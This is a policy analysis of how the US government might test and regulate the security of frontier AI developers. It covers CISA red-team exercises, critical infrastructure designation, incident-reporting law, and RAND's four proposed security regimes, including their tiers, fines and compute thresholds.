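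An organization may be slow to fix a flaw even after a red team reports it. The civilian agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch after CISA's team warned its trusted agents about the web server. In that time, someone published code for exploiting the same flaw. After the exercise, the agency removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which software uses to log in to other systems, and rebuilt whole groups of servers. A developer might find it hard to fit work on that scale around a major training run. For a mandatory regime, Mitch and colleagues suggest deadlines of 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. A voluntary test has no deadline unless the company agrees to one.

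The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, described the last three steps in 2019 as "find-fix-verify". Its assessors explained how they had exploited each weakness, offered to help fix it and returned to check that the same attack would fail. The approach was popular enough to strain the office's resources. A retest limited to the original attack can easily miss weaknesses, because the company may have blocked one route and left a similar one open. The team should also check that it has removed its own tools, given how CISA got into the infrastructure organisation.

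### What the two exercises cannot show about AI developers

Both organisations made mistakes that a frontier developer may have avoided. At the civilian agency, two powerful accounts had passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. Frontier developers probably have stronger security teams than most of the organisations CISA tests, but a good reputation is weak evidence of good security. In 2022 a CISA team broke into a large infrastructure organisation with "a mature cyber posture", and CISA reported that the organisation never detected the team during the test, even when the team tried to set off alarms.

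CISA chose which exercises to publish, presumably those with useful lessons, so the published accounts cannot show how often its teams fail. They also describe attacks over networks, and therefore reveal little about whether an organisation could catch a bribed engineer or a burglar.

A developer's main asset is its model weights, which are difficult to keep in one isolated system because researchers need to use them every day, often on thousands of rented chips. But the weights of a large model take up far more space than the data that left either network unnoticed, which makes it easier to limit how fast anyone can copy them out. Neither exercise tested such a limit.

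The attacker was also weaker than the one that worries governments most. CISA's team succeeded against the civilian agency with publicly known methods. A developer that resisted those methods might have reached SL3 or perhaps SL4, but the result would be little evidence of whether it had reached SL5. Both exercises took place before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work, so the same test might go considerably faster in late 2026.

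### Why companies might refuse, and the case for a purple team

Many developers already have their own red teams or hire outside ones. Mitch and colleagues argue that government teams could still contribute classified intelligence, experience with sensitive isolated networks, and more time for testing. They estimate from several testing companies' websites that private tests typically last two to three months. CISA's infrastructure test lasted no longer than that, so a government test would be more thorough only if the agency committed a team for longer.

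Developers may worry about their trade secrets. During the infrastructure test, CISA's team kept its data on servers it rented from several cloud companies, with encryption and other protections. That may be acceptable for data from an ordinary business network, but a developer would want to agree beforehand on where the government could store details of the developer's training methods, and for how long.

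Privacy is another reason to refuse, because a developer has legal duties to protect its customers' data. The test could also disrupt the company's work. To expel CISA's team completely, the infrastructure organisation would have had to shut down a critical server on which hundreds of systems depended. The defenders stood down instead, which made the test less realistic. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the agency and the company meet first to agree on goals, limits and how to share findings. This agreement could deal with most worries about secrets, privacy and disruption.

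It is less convincing as an answer to companies' fear of enforcement. A developer that reveals serious weaknesses may attract more government scrutiny, and a private agreement cannot stop regulators from using the results.

Mitch and colleagues propose starting with a purple team. This would improve the company's alarms and let both sides get used to working together before the company has to accept an unannounced attack. The civilian agency exercise supports part of this argument, since the agency's defences improved during the joint phase.

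But CISA worked in the opposite order, and its most important finding, that an intruder could go unnoticed for five months, is one a purple team cannot make. Starting with a purple team also teaches the defenders how the government's testers tend to work, so a later red team would have to change its methods to get a fair result. A purple team is still a good place to begin with a developer that would otherwise refuse, provided the agreement includes a date for an unannounced test.

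### Who could do the testing

Military red teams have the most relevant experience. The NSA certifies them, and since at least 2022 they have worked with national laboratories and universities on tests of AI systems. But they have been overstretched for years. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* report for fiscal year 2021 described them as "stretched thin by high demand". A year later, after 49 assessments, DOT&E said "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" had limited tests against teams that imitate foreign states.

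The shortage has continued. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of its March 2026 annual report, called for more red teams and trained testers, and for more expertise in cloud systems and AI, the skills a test of a frontier developer would need most. In 2025, the wider Defense Department was short of more than 20,000 cyber professionals, 7,000 of them in essential positions, so it could not easily move people from other work. DOT&E has also had staff cuts, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the remaining employees had taken on more work than they could handle.

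CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025, according to Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025). Axios also reported that by the end of the year the share was more than a third, and that the Department of Homeland Security had moved some of the remaining staff to immigration work. Those figures imply that about 2,000 people were left.

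CISA's red team was among the parts of the agency affected by the government's efficiency reviews. In March 2025 The Register reported a tester's claim that the government had cancelled a contract, ending the work of a red team of 100 people. CISA issued a public statement about its red team the same day. Mitch and colleagues cite both and conclude that the reviews did reduce the number of red-team staff, but they do not say how many remained.

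By June 2026 CISA was preparing to hire again, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (2026). That month, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) described the agency as still rebuilding. New hires will not immediately make up for the people who left, because a red team depends on experience. Mitch and colleagues note that government testers also go through rigorous training.

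The capacity of the NSA and CAISI is harder to judge. The size of the NSA's workforce is a poor guide to how many of its people could imitate a foreign state's attackers inside a commercial cloud. The agency has also faced pressure to shrink. *Former and current officials clash over CISA's role in US cyber defenses* (Nextgov/FCW, August 2025) reported that the administration had targeted many intelligence agencies for reductions. CAISI's staff evaluate models, so hiring many more of them would not produce a team that could test a company's network and buildings.

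Even if VandeHei is right that only the NSA can red-team top models, other agencies could still test the companies' security. CISA's exercises show that a civilian agency can run a long, realistic network test, and the military services have their own red teams. The NSA could share its intelligence on foreign hackers with these teams, as intelligence agencies already do in the Pentagon's programme.

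Staff could also come from outside the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, help assess frontier models. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, suggests a similar role for Sandia National Laboratories or the Carnegie Mellon institute. Both proposals concern testing models, but some of these centres also work on cybersecurity, so they could add people to a government red team faster than an agency could train new ones.

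### An estimate of the workload

The following figures are an illustration, not an official forecast. They assume that the government tests each developer once a year and that each team has ten people and works on one developer at a time. Each team tests for ten months a year and spends the other two on training and leave.

| | Five developers | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month exercises | 40 team-months | 64 team-months |
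| Teams needed | 4 | 7 |
| People needed | 40 | 70 |
| Three-month tests instead | 15 team-months | 24 team-months |
| Teams needed | 2 | 3 |
| People needed | 20 | 30 |

Retesting each company for a month would add five to eight team-months. Team size is the least certain assumption, since a test that included buildings, suppliers and staff would need more specialists than a network test. AI could reduce the number of people needed by finding weaknesses quickly. The NSA already uses Anthropic's Mythos to test military networks.

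Forty to 70 people is few for the federal government but a large share of the 100 who reportedly worked on CISA's red team before the cuts. The agencies would have to either test fewer of the organisations they now serve or hire people whom AI companies also want. Testing each developer every two years would halve the work, although a developer's network could change a great deal in that time.

An eight-month exercise is also about eight times as long as the window of up to 30 days that Executive Order 14409 sets for testing models. A month can be enough to show that a team can get in. CISA took control of the infrastructure organisation's central Windows server within about two weeks of its first access. But a month would have been far too short to discover that the civilian agency could miss an intruder for five months. Adding testers would not solve this, because the exercise partly measures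 how long an intruder goes unnoticed.

A security assessment therefore needs a schedule separate from model releases. The agency could run a full exercise every year or two and use the 30-day window to check briefly that the developer had made its most urgent repairs. The order does not provide for such a check, so the developer would have to agree to it.

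## Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure

If the US government designated frontier AI as critical infrastructure, developers would get higher priority for federal help, but no agency would gain the power to inspect or test them. Designation adds an industry to the list of sectors that the government considers vital and assigns it a lead agency. Inspection powers come from separate laws, which cover only some of those sectors.

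### How designation works

Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces this wording to the counterterrorism worries of the time, when officials wanted to know which losses would hurt the country most.

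The definition does not fit the theft of model weights well. A spy who copies them leaves the original model running, and customers may notice nothing. Sabotage fits better, because a corrupted model could fail in every bank and hospital that relied on it. Similarly, federal sentencing guidelines increase the punishment for hacking that disrupts critical infrastructure, which copying weights might not do.

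Presidents have decided which sectors count as critical infrastructure. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, named 16 sectors and gave each a lead agency, or two in three cases. The lead agency is the sector's daily contact in government, offers technical help and assesses the sector's risks every two years, while CISA coordinates the overall effort. The Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the list of sectors, approves changes and makes recommendations to the president, so the executive branch could add an AI sector without an act of Congress.

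NSM-22 appears to have remained in force until at least the summer of 2026, but the Trump administration has been changing the system around it. Executive Order 14239, of March 2025, called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for protecting infrastructure. It also called for new policy documents, which were still not available a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, promised to "simplify governance models across infrastructure sectors" and cut redundant advisory bodies. It does not mention NSM-22 or an AI sector.

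### Where developers and data centres stand today

None of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors is specifically for AI. A frontier developer most likely belongs to the information technology sector, as do most commercial data centres. The networks that connect them belong to the communications sector. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads both sectors. A developer that supplies the military is also part of the defense industrial base sector, which the Defense Department leads.

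A company can work in one of these sectors without the government treating it as vital. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told the trade publication CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, through either a new sector or an existing one. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as data centre operators (CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

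The government could single out a few developers without creating a new sector. Hayden said a new programme, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Under NSM-22, CISA also identifies "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the country. Agencies use this list to decide whom to help first, and regulators consider it where appropriate. Adding a few developers to the list would be much quicker than creating a sector, but the list is secret, so outsiders could not tell whether CISA had added them.

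### Proposals for an AI sector

In August, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made the broadest proposal. The proposed AI sector would include model designs and weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to users, with CISA as lead agency. In the report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that existing federal programmes were not built for attacks such as data poisoning and distillation. They also point out that other industries depend on models from only a few companies, so a flaw in one model can spread to all the software built on it. As AI becomes part of power, finance and government services, attacks can spread from AI systems to those services, or from the services to AI systems.

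According to the group's announcement by Justice, Maksimov warned that without "formal national security standards" an attack on AI could disable several industries at once. Designation alone would not create those standards. The report also calls for closer coordination with government, better information sharing and more security research.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower 17th sector for AI data centres, with federal baselines for their physical and cyber security. It focuses mainly on the risk that a power failure or an attack on a data centre could spread to other infrastructure. Iranian drones have attacked data centres owned by Amazon, so the physical danger is real. But a sector limited to data centres would leave out developers' offices, research staff and internal messages, from which a spy could learn their training methods.

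Most published doubts are about whether a new sector would work. Hayden predicted a fight over which agency would lead it, since the Commerce and Treasury Departments have both been prominent in AI policy under Trump. He had seen the same problem with attempts to create a space sector, which required everyone in government to agree on a lead agency. Kolasky thought CISA was well placed to lead but warned against copying the existing sectors, which he called "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning".

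Krell, a critic quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026), complained that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". This is the most serious objection to designation, because CISA has lost about a third of its staff. By CyberScoop's count, CISA already manages eight sectors, and AI would be the ninth.

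A very broad sector could also make it harder to set priorities. In 2006 the DHS inspector general found that the department's national database of important assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. If the AI sector included every chip supplier and server operator, membership would do little to help CISA decide where to send its few red teams.

### What developers would gain

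CISA can already choose to help any company that asks. Designation would mainly give developers a better claim on that help and a regular place in the government's planning.

| Benefit | What a developer could get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for federal services | Incident response, security software and other help, often free | Designation adds no staff or money |
| Threat intelligence | Classified assessments for cleared staff, and warnings of specific threats | Agencies may hold back details to protect their sources |
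| A coordinating council | Private discussions with officials and other companies | Companies choose what to reveal |
| A sector risk plan | A federal review of the industry's main dangers every two years | The review does not test each company's defences |

Direct warnings would probably be the most useful of these. Under NSM-22, an agency that receives intelligence about a specific and credible threat should promptly warn the target. The Director of National Intelligence also prepares a yearly classified assessment, with a version for infrastructure owners who hold clearances. This could help a developer plan its defences, but it would be too slow to stop an intruder already at work.

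The value of a council depends on ANCHOR-CI, a new framework that DHS launched on 1 July 2026. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which DHS abolished in March 2025. The earlier framework had let companies exchange sensitive information with the government for nearly two decades, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA appoints the members, and key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws, CyberScoop reported. Without that exemption, developers might hesitate to discuss a break-in with officials and competitors in the room.

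ANCHOR-CI also allows cross-sector councils for emerging threats, so frontier developers might be able to meet with cloud companies and power suppliers through one before an AI sector exists. Kolasky said it was still an open question whether the new system would improve on the old one.

### The 2022 incident-reporting law

The one new duty that designation might bring is reporting attacks. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring certain organisations in the critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. On 10 November 2026, the final rule was still under White House review, and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate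 Waits*).

Large developers may have to report even without an AI sector. CISA's proposed rule, from April 2024, would cover companies above a certain size in any of the 16 sectors. It would also cover some businesses under other criteria, such as those that supply certain information technology products to the federal government. Each company would decide which sector best matched its work, and a large AI developer would probably choose information technology and so be covered. A separate AI sector could remove some doubt about whether developers are covered, but CISA would still have to make the reporting rule apply to that sector.

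The final rule may be narrower than the proposal. Many commenters wanted it to cover fewer companies and impose less work. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) write in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the public meetings CISA held on the rule in June 2026 may indicate how it will settle the main disputes.

The Act treats a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, so the theft of weights from a covered developer should qualify even if every service kept running. This makes the reporting law a better fit for frontier AI than the definition of critical infrastructure. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company believes an incident has occurred. A developer whose monitoring was as poor as that of the civilian agency CISA tested in 2023 would be most in need of a test, but it would report nothing because it would not have noticed the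 theft.

Developers can already report incidents to CISA voluntarily, and a federal programme can protect the information from public disclosure. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form, which covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. Voluntary reporting does not let CISA look for intruders that a developer has missed.

### Why the government could inspect chemical plants

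Designation as critical infrastructure does little without a specific law, as the regulation of chemical plants shows. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards rested on a 2006 statute that authorised DHS to regulate security at plants holding dangerous chemicals. Plants had to report what they stored, and those that DHS identified as high-risk, eventually more than 3,000, also had to submit security plans and admit inspectors.

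The department could fine a plant that did not comply and, in serious cases, order it to stop operating. A plant with only small amounts of dangerous chemicals belonged to the same critical sector but faced no inspections under the programme, because inspections depended on the statute and the risk the plant posed.

The programme's authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul, who has also blocked a long renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law, objected to quick passage in the Senate. CISA could then no longer inspect plants, demand security plans or penalise failures under the programme. It could still offer plants free advice and visits through the voluntary ChemLock programme.

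The chemical industry remained a critical sector after the lapse, although plants could now turn the inspectors away. Nine months later, Biden included the industry again in NSM-22, with DHS as its lead agency.

Government powers over other sectors also come from specific laws. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees security at the plants it licenses, and a separate statute lets the Energy Secretary give orders to electricity companies during a declared grid emergency.

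### What Congress would have to add

NSM-22 contains strong language about minimum security requirements, but agencies may set them only "consistent with their authorities". Where those authorities are insufficient, the lead agency has to draft a request to Congress. If CISA became the lead agency for AI, it could therefore study developers' weaknesses and recommend a testing law, but it could not test a developer that refused.

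NSM-22 comes closest to creating an inspection power in its provisions on federal contracts. Biden told the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to include security audit rights in government-wide contracts for critical infrastructure. He also told agencies to attach security requirements to grants and loans where the law allowed. These terms could apply to a developer that sells to civilian agencies, or to a data centre built with federal money. A company could avoid them by forgoing federal contracts and funding.

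To make assessments mandatory, Congress would first have to decide which companies to cover. It could follow the chemical programme and choose them by risk, for example by the capabilities of their models, instead of covering every company in an AI sector. The law would also need to let an agency test those companies' networks and penalise any that failed to fix the weaknesses found.

The security standard would be harder to write. The chemical law set broad performance standards and let plants choose how to meet them, and the department could not reject a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure. This approach would suit frontier AI, since experts disagree about which measures would stop a foreign state. It would also make assessment harder, because assessors could not use a checklist to establish whether an unusual defence worked.

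A Senate bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to certain frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill concerns access to models, so the NSA would still need separate authority to test the companies' networks. Congress could grant that authority without creating a critical infrastructure sector for AI. It should avoid setting an expiry date, because one senator's objection could delay renewal until the authority lapses.

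## RAND's four designs for a security regime

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, which Mitch and colleagues published through RAND on 7 October 2025, is the most detailed public proposal for checking AI developers' security. It appeared eight months before the White House's June directives and contains four designs. Under SAFE-AI, Congress would create a regulator that could test and fine developers. SecureAI would make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Under FASSO, an industry consortium would certify its own members. Under the fourth design, government agencies would provide voluntary help, with no binding standard.

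RAND does not recommend one design over the others. It argues that the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think advanced AI is and whether they trust market incentives to make companies protect it.

### Lessons from other industries

The researchers compared security rules in other American industries and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity field between January and March 2025. They say they studied seven sets of rules but list eight. They concluded that a working regime needs four elements: an organisation with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to check that companies meet them; and a way to enforce them.

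| Industry | Who runs the rules | What RAND found |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | Federal health department | The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose |
| Cloud services for government | FedRAMP, a federal authorisation programme | Delays led some agencies to use services that FedRAMP had not authorised |
| Defence contracting | Defense Department, through contract terms | Companies vouched for their own security, and audits in 2019 found basic controls missing |
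| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Plants with repeated or serious problems get more inspections, and the commission can revoke a licence |
| Electricity | An industry body, with federal enforcement | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| Payment cards | An industry council | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |

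The clearest lesson is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. Some of the defence contractors audited in 2019 did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The department now makes many of them hire outside assessors. Health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, then found widespread failures when they began auditing. The payment-card case shows that outside checks are also unreliable if the test they use is weak.

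Mitch and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. Some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees were working for AI developers at the time. The study also covers mainly American rules, and political bargaining may have shaped some of them. Most importantly, the cases show what makes companies comply, but there is too little public data on how secure those companies became to determine which approach works best or whether compliance would stop a foreign intelligence service.

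### SAFE-AI: a regulator with the power to test

SAFE-AI is the only mandatory design. Congress would turn CAISI into an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department and give it the power to set requirements, inspect companies and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions. It would also sort developers into tiers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

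| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 operations | A plan to stop state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests and continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | A plan to meet baseline controls, and yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10^23 | Registration, baseline controls and self-certification |

The baseline would specify controls that roughly match SL3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Tier 1 developers would also have to achieve certain results, such as preventing a sophisticated state from copying or altering model weights, but could choose their own methods. As with the chemical-plant rules, the regulator would have to judge whether an unusual defence was good enough.

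RAND says SAFE-AI would defend against state attackers, but it rates the resulting security at roughly SL3 and SL4. A developer could therefore satisfy the regulator and still lose its weights to a top-priority state operation of the type SL5 covers.

RAND's table sets no lower limit for the lowest tier, so read literally it would require a student to register a small model and protect it with controls meant for SL3. The tiers are only illustrative, but a real law would need a minimum model size.

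### How a developer could fail and be fined

A developer that has trained a model with 10^27 operations, ten times the Tier 1 threshold, would register it through a secure government portal, reporting the estimated compute, the type of model and where the computing took place. RAND sets no deadline for registration. If developers registered only after training, the weights could sit on poorly protected servers for months, so Congress should require registration before training.

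The developer then examines its own weaknesses, including those in its staff practices and suppliers, and submits a security plan. The institute reviews the plan and sends inspectors, who visit the premises, interview engineers and executives, and compare what they find with the plan. Every quarter, the developer reports minor incidents and how quickly its staff detected and dealt with them. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Employees can report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

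Next, a red team from the NSA or CISA attacks the network. Suppose it reaches the storage area that holds the weights and copies out a harmless marker file undetected. The team reports this to the institute. RAND does not specify whether failing such a test is itself a violation, but in this example the institute decides that the failure proves the developer has not met the standard for protecting weights.

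Before any fine, the developer gets a corrective action plan with 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones. Compliance officers check progress in monthly video meetings, so they might review a critical repair only once before its deadline. If the developer finishes on time, it returns to good standing without a penalty.

RAND's example fines range from $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, such as late incident reports, and from $500,000 to $10 million for repeated failures to put core controls in place. Fines for critical violations, such as systemic security failures, start at $10 million and can grow by $5 million a day. At that rate, a developer that finished its repairs 20 days after the 30-day deadline would owe $110 million.

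RAND would also cap total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. One with $1 billion in revenue would reach its $20 million cap after two days, and further delay would add nothing to its fines. A company that used its best model only for internal research and sold very little could almost ignore the fines. Congress could avoid this by basing the cap on development spending instead.

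For repeated or severe violations, the institute could impose a stronger penalty by suspending the developer from training or deploying frontier models until it fixed the problem. This would put great pressure on a company in a close race with competitors, but it would not protect the weights the company already had. The institute could also publicly name the developer and describe the violation, but only after the repairs were finished, because spies would learn from an earlier notice where to look.

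SAFE-AI would remove the main legal obstacle to testing today, which is the need for the developer's consent. RAND's outline does not cover customers' messages or systems that belong to a cloud company. It also describes no way to contest an inspection or a fine, apart from the board's oversight. A law with no way to contest them would be easier to challenge in court.

### Whether training compute still measures risk

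RAND uses training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on regulation in the United States and the European Union, defends this measure as the best initial filter because regulators can measure compute early and outsiders can verify it. Developers would also find it hard to cheat, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of being caught.

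But the connection between compute and capability has weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which received extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77 percent, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's initial training. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, and rules typically count only the small model's compute. Tools such as web search can improve a finished model without further training.

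Newer models do not always use more training compute. GPT-5 used less than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that compute thresholds still help identify models that deserve attention but cannot govern what happens after training.

These problems are less serious for SAFE-AI than for rules about individual models, because RAND assigns companies to tiers. A developer with one model above 10^26 operations would have to secure its systems and staff to the Tier 1 standard, which would help protect its smaller models too. But a company that approached the frontier without crossing the threshold, perhaps by imitating someone else's model, would be in Tier 2 and face no government penetration test. Its model might also be easier to steal, since smaller models take less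 time to copy.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of American developers in Tier 1 would be much smaller, because these figures are worldwide and one company may have several such models. But even a few more companies would strain government red teams that already lack staff.

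Tier 2 could take up more of the institute's resources. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 operations. If the institute had to audit most of their American developers every year, it could, like the health regulator, have far more companies than its investigators could check. The board would need to raise the lower threshold almost immediately. RAND lets the board set the thresholds, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends having a way to update them.

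A law written now should use capability as a second trigger alongside compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Executive Order 14409 creates a narrower test by letting the NSA director decide which models have crossed a threshold of hacking ability. Capability can be tested only after the weights exist, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. A compute trigger could therefore bring the largest developers under the rules before training, and capability tests could add any it missed.

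### SecureAI: security as a condition of federal sales

SecureAI would not need a new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and officials would write it into federal purchasing rules. FedRAMP, which already authorises cloud services for government use, would run an AI branch.

The scheme addresses a gap in the current system. Agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but not all of the approval's security controls apply to the network where the developer built the model. An intruder on that network could corrupt a model before it reached the government.

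FedRAMP would first decide how sensitive the government's use of a model was. The developer would choose an accredited private assessor, undergo a security test and submit a plan. Authorisation might last two years, during which the developer would scan for flaws, report incidents and accept further audits. FedRAMP could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer did not fix its weaknesses.

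SecureAI is stricter than SAFE-AI on paper. It would require the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 for uses such as personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement and similar data, and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret work. The SL5 requirement would be very hard to enforce because, as Anthropic admitted in August, no frontier developer yet meets the standard for stopping state attackers. The NSA already uses Anthropic's Mythos to test military networks, so strict enforcement would force the government to give up models it relies on. Officials would probably grant exceptions or weaken the requirement instead.

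Mitch and colleagues warn that overly demanding requirements could discourage companies from seeking government work. A company with large consumer sales could decide that defending its entire research network against a foreign state would cost more than federal contracts were worth, or it could apply only for the lowest tier.

Developers would also have a reason to choose lenient assessors, and few private firms have testers with the intelligence experience that RAND expects at SL4. SecureAI could reliably enforce good commercial security, but government testers would have to check any claim that a developer can stop state attackers.

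### FASSO: certification by the industry

FASSO would be a new consortium, with one committee to write standards, another to certify developers and a third to accredit auditors. A neutral panel would settle disputes. Government representatives could attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would agree to follow the rules. Each would register its models, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. The consortium would publish the results and could suspend or withdraw the certification of a member that failed to correct its problems.

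The industry has some foundations for a certification scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published safety policies, and two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, already develop security practices. But neither group is large enough to run one, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have based their policies on different security standards.

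A consortium would know which controls developers could use without slowing their research, and could update its rules quickly. RAND also suggests that companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But the members would be competitors, and a standard that only the richest could afford would drive others out, so the consortium would probably choose one too weak to stop a state attacker.

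RAND cites the electricity and payment-card industries as evidence that enforcing industry rules still depends on powers granted by government. The history of the electricity industry supports this well. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, power companies created a body to set voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body itself asked Congress for stronger powers. In 2005, two years after a larger blackout, Congress made the standards enforceable. A 2019 federal review found that the enforceable standards still left out some recommended cybersecurity practices.

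Payment cards are a poor example for RAND's argument. According to RAND's comparison, the rules come from the industry council rather than a statute. They work largely because most shops need to take card payments, and card companies can require them to comply before they do. Private rules can therefore be effective when someone in the industry controls access to something every member needs.

Frontier AI has no comparable gatekeeper. Cloud companies come closest, since most developers need their computers, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI models, so they would be setting security terms for their rivals without being bound by anyone else's. An AI consortium would therefore probably need government backing sooner than the card industry did. Congress could make FASSO's standards legally binding, as it did with the electricity industry's standards, as long as a government agency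 could reject any that were too weak.

### Voluntary help from agencies

Under RAND's least demanding option, agencies would help developers in particular areas, and the companies would decide what help to accept. Of the four designs, this is the closest to current policy, since NSPM-11 offers partnerships on similar terms.

RAND begins with technical standards. It compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with existing government and industry standards and found several that had no formal standard. One of these was a system that tests the defences by repeatedly trying to steal the weights. RAND wants NIST to lead in filling these gaps. It also calls for pilot trials of software and hardware that limit how fast data can leave a protected system, which could make it impractical to steal a complete set of weights even after a break-in.

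Agencies could also help by sharing better intelligence. One industry expert told RAND that they share too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend on security. RAND proposes a single federal contact for developers and suggests that the NSA or CISA might be better suited to intelligence work than CAISI. It also recommends security clearances for some employees, or declassified summaries that developers could circulate more widely. Agencies could also lend developers red teams, perhaps starting with purple-team exercises.

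Government help with vetting staff would be harder to arrange than NSPM-11 suggests. Full security clearances are open only to US citizens, while the industry relies heavily on foreign-born researchers. The government could instead check employees for links to foreign intelligence services without granting a clearance, but RAND says this would require new legal authority. More simply, a developer could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. Chemical plants once screened people against a terrorism watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism. However, a pass-or-fail result can be wrong, and employees have little chance to challenge it.

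### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues rate each design on three questions. The ratings below are their judgements, which they explain briefly. They use no scoring formula and do not measure security outcomes.

| Design | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
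| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary help | Low | Low | High |

The order is plausible, but some ratings are less certain than they look. FASSO scores "high" for limiting the burden on industry, yet a later table in the same report calls its burden "moderate". SAFE-AI's two "high" ratings assume that the institute has enough inspectors and access to red teams, and that its powers last. Health privacy rules are also mandatory, but auditors found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Congress let the chemical-plant inspection programme lapse in 2023.

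An underfunded SAFE-AI could be worse than a well-run SecureAI, because developers would pay to comply but the government would rarely test them. With enough testers, SAFE-AI is the only design that could subject a reluctant developer to a test attack by people who know how foreign states operate. The White House has so far chosen partnerships with willing companies, the approach RAND rates lowest for security.

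## Proposals from other researchers and from AI companies

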